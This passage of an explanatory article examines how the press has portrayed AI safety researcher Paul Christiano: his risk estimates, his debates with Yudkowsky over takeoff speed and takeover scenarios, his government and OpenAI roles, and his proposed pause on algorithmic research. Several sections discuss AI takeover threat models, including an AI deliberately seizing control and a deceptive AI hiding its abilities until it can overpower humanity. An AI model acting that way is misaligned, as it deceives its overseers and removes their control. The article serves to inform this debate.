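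This is a good reason not to treat a move from 10% to 15% as news, but the numbers are still worth reporting because words proved even easier to distort. Christiano said "high risk" in Toronto, and within days reports said that AI "may try" to take over or "will probably" kill most people. A rough 10% at least rules out both a negligible risk and a near certainty. The estimate also doesn't need to be precise to matter, since few people would board the aircraft in Axios's comparison even if the risk were 3%.

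## Does the press place him with Yudkowsky, with the AI companies, or with neither?

When Christiano took a government job in 2024, several outlets called him a "doomer", an often disparaging word for someone who thinks an AI catastrophe is likely. This grouped him with Eliezer Yudkowsky, who thinks one is close to certain. Since Christiano joined the OpenAI Foundation's board in September 2026, other writers have treated him as a company insider and asked why he serves a business he considers dangerous. Neither description is accurate. He shares Yudkowsky's basic fear, but for years he has disputed Yudkowsky's account of how an AI takeover would happen and how little people could do to prevent it. He expects ordinary research and policy to help, which largely explains why he works with governments and AI companies.

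### What he and Yudkowsky disagree about

Yudkowsky co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), one of the first organisations to work on AI alignment. In June 2022 he published a long list of reasons to expect advanced AI to kill everyone. Christiano answered the same month with *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022).

Christiano began with the many points on which he and Yudkowsky agreed. He thought powerful AI systems had a good chance of deliberately and permanently taking control from humanity. This might happen in an abrupt coup, and people might not agree that the danger was real until it was already serious. He expected that once AI had a large impact, it would transform the world beyond recognition within years, possibly months. In 2019 he had doubted that humanity would rise to such a challenge, and the response to COVID made him doubt it more.

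Yudkowsky argues that people must get alignment right on the first critical try, because they will not get another if the AI is able to take over. Christiano accepted this but thought researchers could learn a great deal beforehand from experiments and failures with weaker systems. He worried that companies can build valuable products without solving alignment, so nothing forces them to solve it in time. He thought this made the institutional problem vastly harder, but not the scientific one.

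The two also disagreed about the order of events. Yudkowsky often describes an AI that hides its abilities until it can build nanotechnology and overpower humanity in one blow. Christiano thought this unlikely because developers keep training their models to do impressive work, so a model that held back would lose out to one that did not. He therefore expected weaker systems to do remarkable research, possibly including work on alignment, before any AI could build such nanotechnology.

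Their main practical disagreement was over the "pivotal act", Yudkowsky's term for a drastic step that stops anyone from building a dangerous AI. For instance, the first developer with a safe and very powerful AI might use it to restrict everyone's access to powerful computers. Christiano objected that a company strong enough to do this could also dictate a new world order, and that governments would correctly see it as a threat to their existence. He preferred to influence policy by the usual routes. He wrote that success on that scale would be historically unusual, but still much more likely than Yudkowsky thought human survival was.

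Above all, Christiano thought Yudkowsky was far too confident. He pointed out that Yudkowsky had wrongly bet against the Higgs boson and had expected real AI to come from a small group rather than a large industry. Two wrong predictions are weak evidence against a whole worldview, and Christiano admitted that he stated most of his disagreements without arguing for them. His own, more modest conclusion was that people mostly do not know how hard alignment is and may well fail at it even if it is easy.

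### The argument over takeoff speed

Takeoff speed is how quickly AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it. In September 2021 Yudkowsky wrote a running commentary on "Takeoff Speeds", an essay Christiano had published in 2018, and the two then debated it in an online chat. The first part of the commentary is headed "Slower takeoff means faster progress". This is because a gradual takeoff has to start earlier, so AI would already be changing the world a great deal before it became superintelligent.

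The blogger Scott Alexander summarised the debate in *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* (2022). Christiano had put his view as a prediction that can be checked: world output will double over some complete four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. An economy that doubles every T years has an annual growth rate of

$$g = 2^{1/T} - 1$$

Alexander gave the current doubling time as about 25 years, or 2.8% growth a year. Doubling in four years takes about 19% a year, and doubling in one year takes 100%. Christiano was therefore predicting years of growth at around seven times today's rate before growth became even faster. During that time, governments could react, and researchers could test AI systems slightly weaker than the dangerous ones.

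Yudkowsky replied that smooth progress might not look smooth from outside. Regulators could keep useful AI off the market, and a deceptive AI could hide its abilities, so output might barely change until it was too late. He also doubted that progress would be smooth at all. He argued that chimpanzee brains differ from human brains mainly in size, yet only humans built nuclear power stations. Christiano answered that evolution had never selected chimpanzees for doing science or making technology, so a small change could unlock a lot of unused ability. He said AI companies, by contrast, work hard to make their products useful, so they are unlikely to miss such easy gains. Alexander found this convincing enough to stop giving the chimpanzee comparison much weight.

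By September 2026 Christiano had moved closer to Yudkowsky on the speed of AI progress. In his statement on joining the OpenAI board, he wrote that within six months of AI research being fully automated, algorithms could improve more than they had in the nearly ten years since the invention of the Transformer, the design behind today's language models. World output has not come close to doubling since 2022, so if such rapid improvement came soon and output then doubled within a year, Yudkowsky would win on Christiano's own test. That would not refute Christiano entirely, since he had told Alexander there was about a one-in-three chance of a fast takeoff. He has also been right so far about the order of events, because AI systems have produced hundreds of new mathematical results without first going through runaway self-improvement.

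### How writers present the two men

Alexander drew the clearest contrast between Christiano and Yudkowsky, but he was writing for readers who already followed the argument. The Bankless podcast reached a more casual audience in 2023, and its question about Yudkowsky's scenario let Christiano say how far he agreed.

The Daily Beast's *The AI Doomers Have Infiltrated Washington* (March 2024) grouped Christiano with Yudkowsky among "new age ideologues" who, it said, believe AI will become conscious and wipe out humanity. It described Yudkowsky as a loud voice among AI doomers and Christiano as a leading one. Neither man's argument depends on consciousness, since an AI with the wrong goals and enough power would be just as dangerous if it felt nothing. The article also wrongly treated Christiano's 50% estimate as the chance that AI would eradicate humanity, as The Independent had a year earlier.

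Other reports on the same government job left Yudkowsky out, as did Axios, Dellinger and Wilkins when they wrote about Christiano's place on the OpenAI board. That is reasonable in a short news story, but a reader who sees the word "doomer" with no comparison is likely to think of Yudkowsky, the best-known one. A commenter under Christiano's 2022 post used the post to correct people who imagined a single "safety" camp opposed to a camp of optimists. The commenter thought most people working on alignment were closer to Christiano than to Yudkowsky.

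### The dispute over his government job

The word "doomer" spread with the news that Christiano might join the US AI Safety Institute at NIST. VentureBeat's *NIST staffers revolt against potential appointment of effective altruist AI researcher* (March 2024), which cited at least two anonymous sources with direct knowledge of the situation, reported that staff members and scientists had threatened to resign. They reportedly feared that his links to effective altruism and longtermism would compromise the institute's objectivity. Effective altruists try to use evidence and reason to do the most good, and longtermists give priority to humanity's long-term future. Critics say that many of them worry about a future AI catastrophe at the expense of present harms such as bias and misinformation. The movement's reputation had also suffered from its association with Sam Bankman-Fried, the jailed founder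 of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX.

One source said the agency had rushed Christiano through the hiring process without staff knowing. VentureBeat also reported, without naming a source, that the appointment had come directly from Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo. It did not say how many people had threatened to leave, whether its sources worked at NIST, or what Christiano's links to effective altruism were.

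The only expert VentureBeat quoted by name was Divyansh Kaushik of the Federation of American Scientists. He called Christiano "extremely qualified" for work that President Biden's executive order on AI had assigned to NIST, including on chemical, biological and nuclear risks. But he understood why scientists used to careful measurement would be apprehensive about testing for hypothetical risks, and he hoped Raimondo would reconsider if one hire was going to make NIST's best people leave.

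On 16 April 2024, NIST confirmed the appointment in *U.S. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo Announces Expansion of U.S. AI Safety Institute*. Raimondo named Christiano head of AI safety and appointed four other new members of the leadership team. The announcement does not mention any dispute, so the claims of resignation threats and rushed hiring still rest on anonymous sources. None of the reports names anyone who resigned.

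Ars Technica put "AI doomer" in its headline the next day. The article, which Slashdot reposted at length in *Feds Appoint 'AI Doomer' To Run US AI Safety Institute*, called the staff opposition a rumour and VentureBeat's report controversial, but it gave Christiano's "doomer" views as the apparent reason for the revolt. The Daily Beast had already done much the same. VentureBeat had not used the word or printed any of his estimates, and its sources had complained about effective altruism. Slashdot's headline was also wrong about the job, because Elizabeth Kelly was the institute's director and Christiano was in charge of one part of its work. SiliconANGLE's *Five new members added to the US AI Safety Institute* (2024) said people had called him a "former AI doomer", though nothing in the article suggested that he had changed his mind.

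Slashdot's readers argued about whether a pessimist can test AI models fairly. One preferred a paranoid gatekeeper to a trusting one, while another thought an overly negative view was as bad as an overly positive one. Christiano's record gives some reason for confidence. ARC tested GPT-4 under his leadership and reported reassuring results, which someone who wanted to frighten people would be unlikely to report.

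### From Anthropic's trust to OpenAI's board

Christiano had a formal tie to an AI company before he joined the government. Vox reported in September 2023 that he was one of the first trustees of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group with no financial stake in the company that helps choose its directors. Neither the OpenAI Foundation nor Axios mentioned the trust when he joined the Foundation's board on 9 September 2026. It would have been useful context, because he had taken on a similar oversight role at one of OpenAI's main rivals.

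Axios called him an "AI safety official" in its headline, and TechCrunch called him a "prominent AI doomer". Writing for the French technology site Clubic, Rahmoune (2026) used "catastrophiste", which means much the same as "doomer", in *OpenAI : un chercheur catastrophiste sur l'avenir de l'IA rejoint le conseil d'administration*. Rahmoune also took his appointment to OpenAI's board as proof that the company was beginning to take safety seriously.

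Christiano wrote that joining OpenAI's board was neither an endorsement nor a criticism of its safety practices in particular. He did not think the AI industry, OpenAI included, was on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. The news site 凤凰网 gave readers in China both points in *OpenAI新董事严厉警告：AI失控将是灾难性的，大多数人可能丧命* (2026), which relayed a Business Insider report. The headline translates as "OpenAI's new director sternly warns: losing control of AI would be catastrophic, and most people could die". It is alarming, but readers can learn from it what he fears and what would have to happen first, which they can't learn from the word "doomer".

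"Doomer" also suggests someone who has given up. Christiano wrote that developers could do a lot on their own to reduce the danger, and he didn't treat an AI takeover as inevitable in any of his estimates.

The new post created a conflict of interest because he was still a senior technical adviser at CAISI, the government's renamed AI Safety Institute. The Foundation announced that in his advisory role he would recuse himself from all matters related to OpenAI and from all model evaluations. The second recusal also keeps him away from tests of OpenAI's competitors, so the government loses his help with the work NIST originally hired him to do, which was to design and run such tests.

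### Why he wants work on algorithms to stop

Two months after joining the board, Christiano told Patel that AI companies should stop improving their training algorithms until they could protect them from theft. Constantin reported that Christiano meant both pre-training, in which a model learns from huge amounts of text and other data, and the reinforcement learning that follows. He did not say what anyone at OpenAI thought about this.

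Christiano argues that companies may one day need to slow down because their models have become too dangerous, and that they can safely do so only if they are ahead. A better algorithm lets a developer get a stronger model from the same computing power, and it is easy to copy once someone has seen it. An adversary that steals it can keep advancing while the careful company waits. Every improvement a company makes while its security is weak could therefore make a later pause harder, which is why Christiano called the present course bad for US national security.

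He thought security was very weak. He said "extremely unsophisticated actors" had recently got inside both OpenAI and Anthropic and reached Slack or OpenAI's shared code, with enough access to take most of the companies' work on algorithms. He expected repairs to take months at a minimum, possibly six to 12.

The argument is strong against theft but weaker against rivals who make the same discoveries themselves, because they would use the pause to catch up. Christiano also said that new methods spread loosely even in normal conditions, and better computer security will not stop researchers from changing jobs or talking to each other. He admitted that few people shared his view, but thought a pause would be reasonably likely if everyone at OpenAI and Anthropic agreed on it.

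Christiano wanted companies to stop one kind of research until they had fixed a particular problem. This is much narrower than the indefinite, worldwide halt to large training runs that Yudkowsky called for in a 2023 essay for TIME.

### Warning of disaster while serving OpenAI

Dellinger and Wilkins both accused Christiano of inconsistency after his first lecture in Toronto. Dellinger wrote in Gizmodo that if Christiano believes OpenAI is creating technology that could destroy humanity, it is probably fair to expect more from him than warnings and promises of better oversight. Dellinger added that some researchers raising the alarm work for nonprofits that need donations, and that urgency helps them raise money, though he thought it might be too cynical to look only at that.

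Wilkins was harsher in Futurism. He compared Christiano to a version of Miles Dyson, the engineer in *Terminator 2*, who learns his work will annihilate humanity and keeps going to the office anyway. He asked why researchers who believed such warnings were not "ripping the wires out of the walls".

Christiano had explained in September that he joined because he believed OpenAI could significantly reduce the risk if it "rises to the occasion", and because he hoped to bring expertise to the committee that oversees its safety practices. He wrote that developers could slow down when necessary, share evidence about the dangers and how well their precautions work, and agree on common safety standards. These steps could also prepare the way for the national and international coordination he thought the world would need.

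The comparison with Dyson does not work because Christiano, unlike Dyson, does not build the machine. He oversees a company that would carry on without him, and he has no vote on its board. He has also done more than warn. In an interview that Patel published the day Wilkins's article came out, Christiano told companies, including the one he helps oversee, to stop part of their research.

His critics would have a stronger argument if they said that his presence makes OpenAI look safer than it is. Rahmoune drew that conclusion within a day of the announcement, despite Christiano's disclaimer. Christiano answers that people should judge OpenAI and every other developer by behaviour and results that outsiders can verify. His decision to join should be judged the same way. If OpenAI keeps improving its algorithms with weak security while he sits on its safety committee, his case for being there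 will become less convincing.
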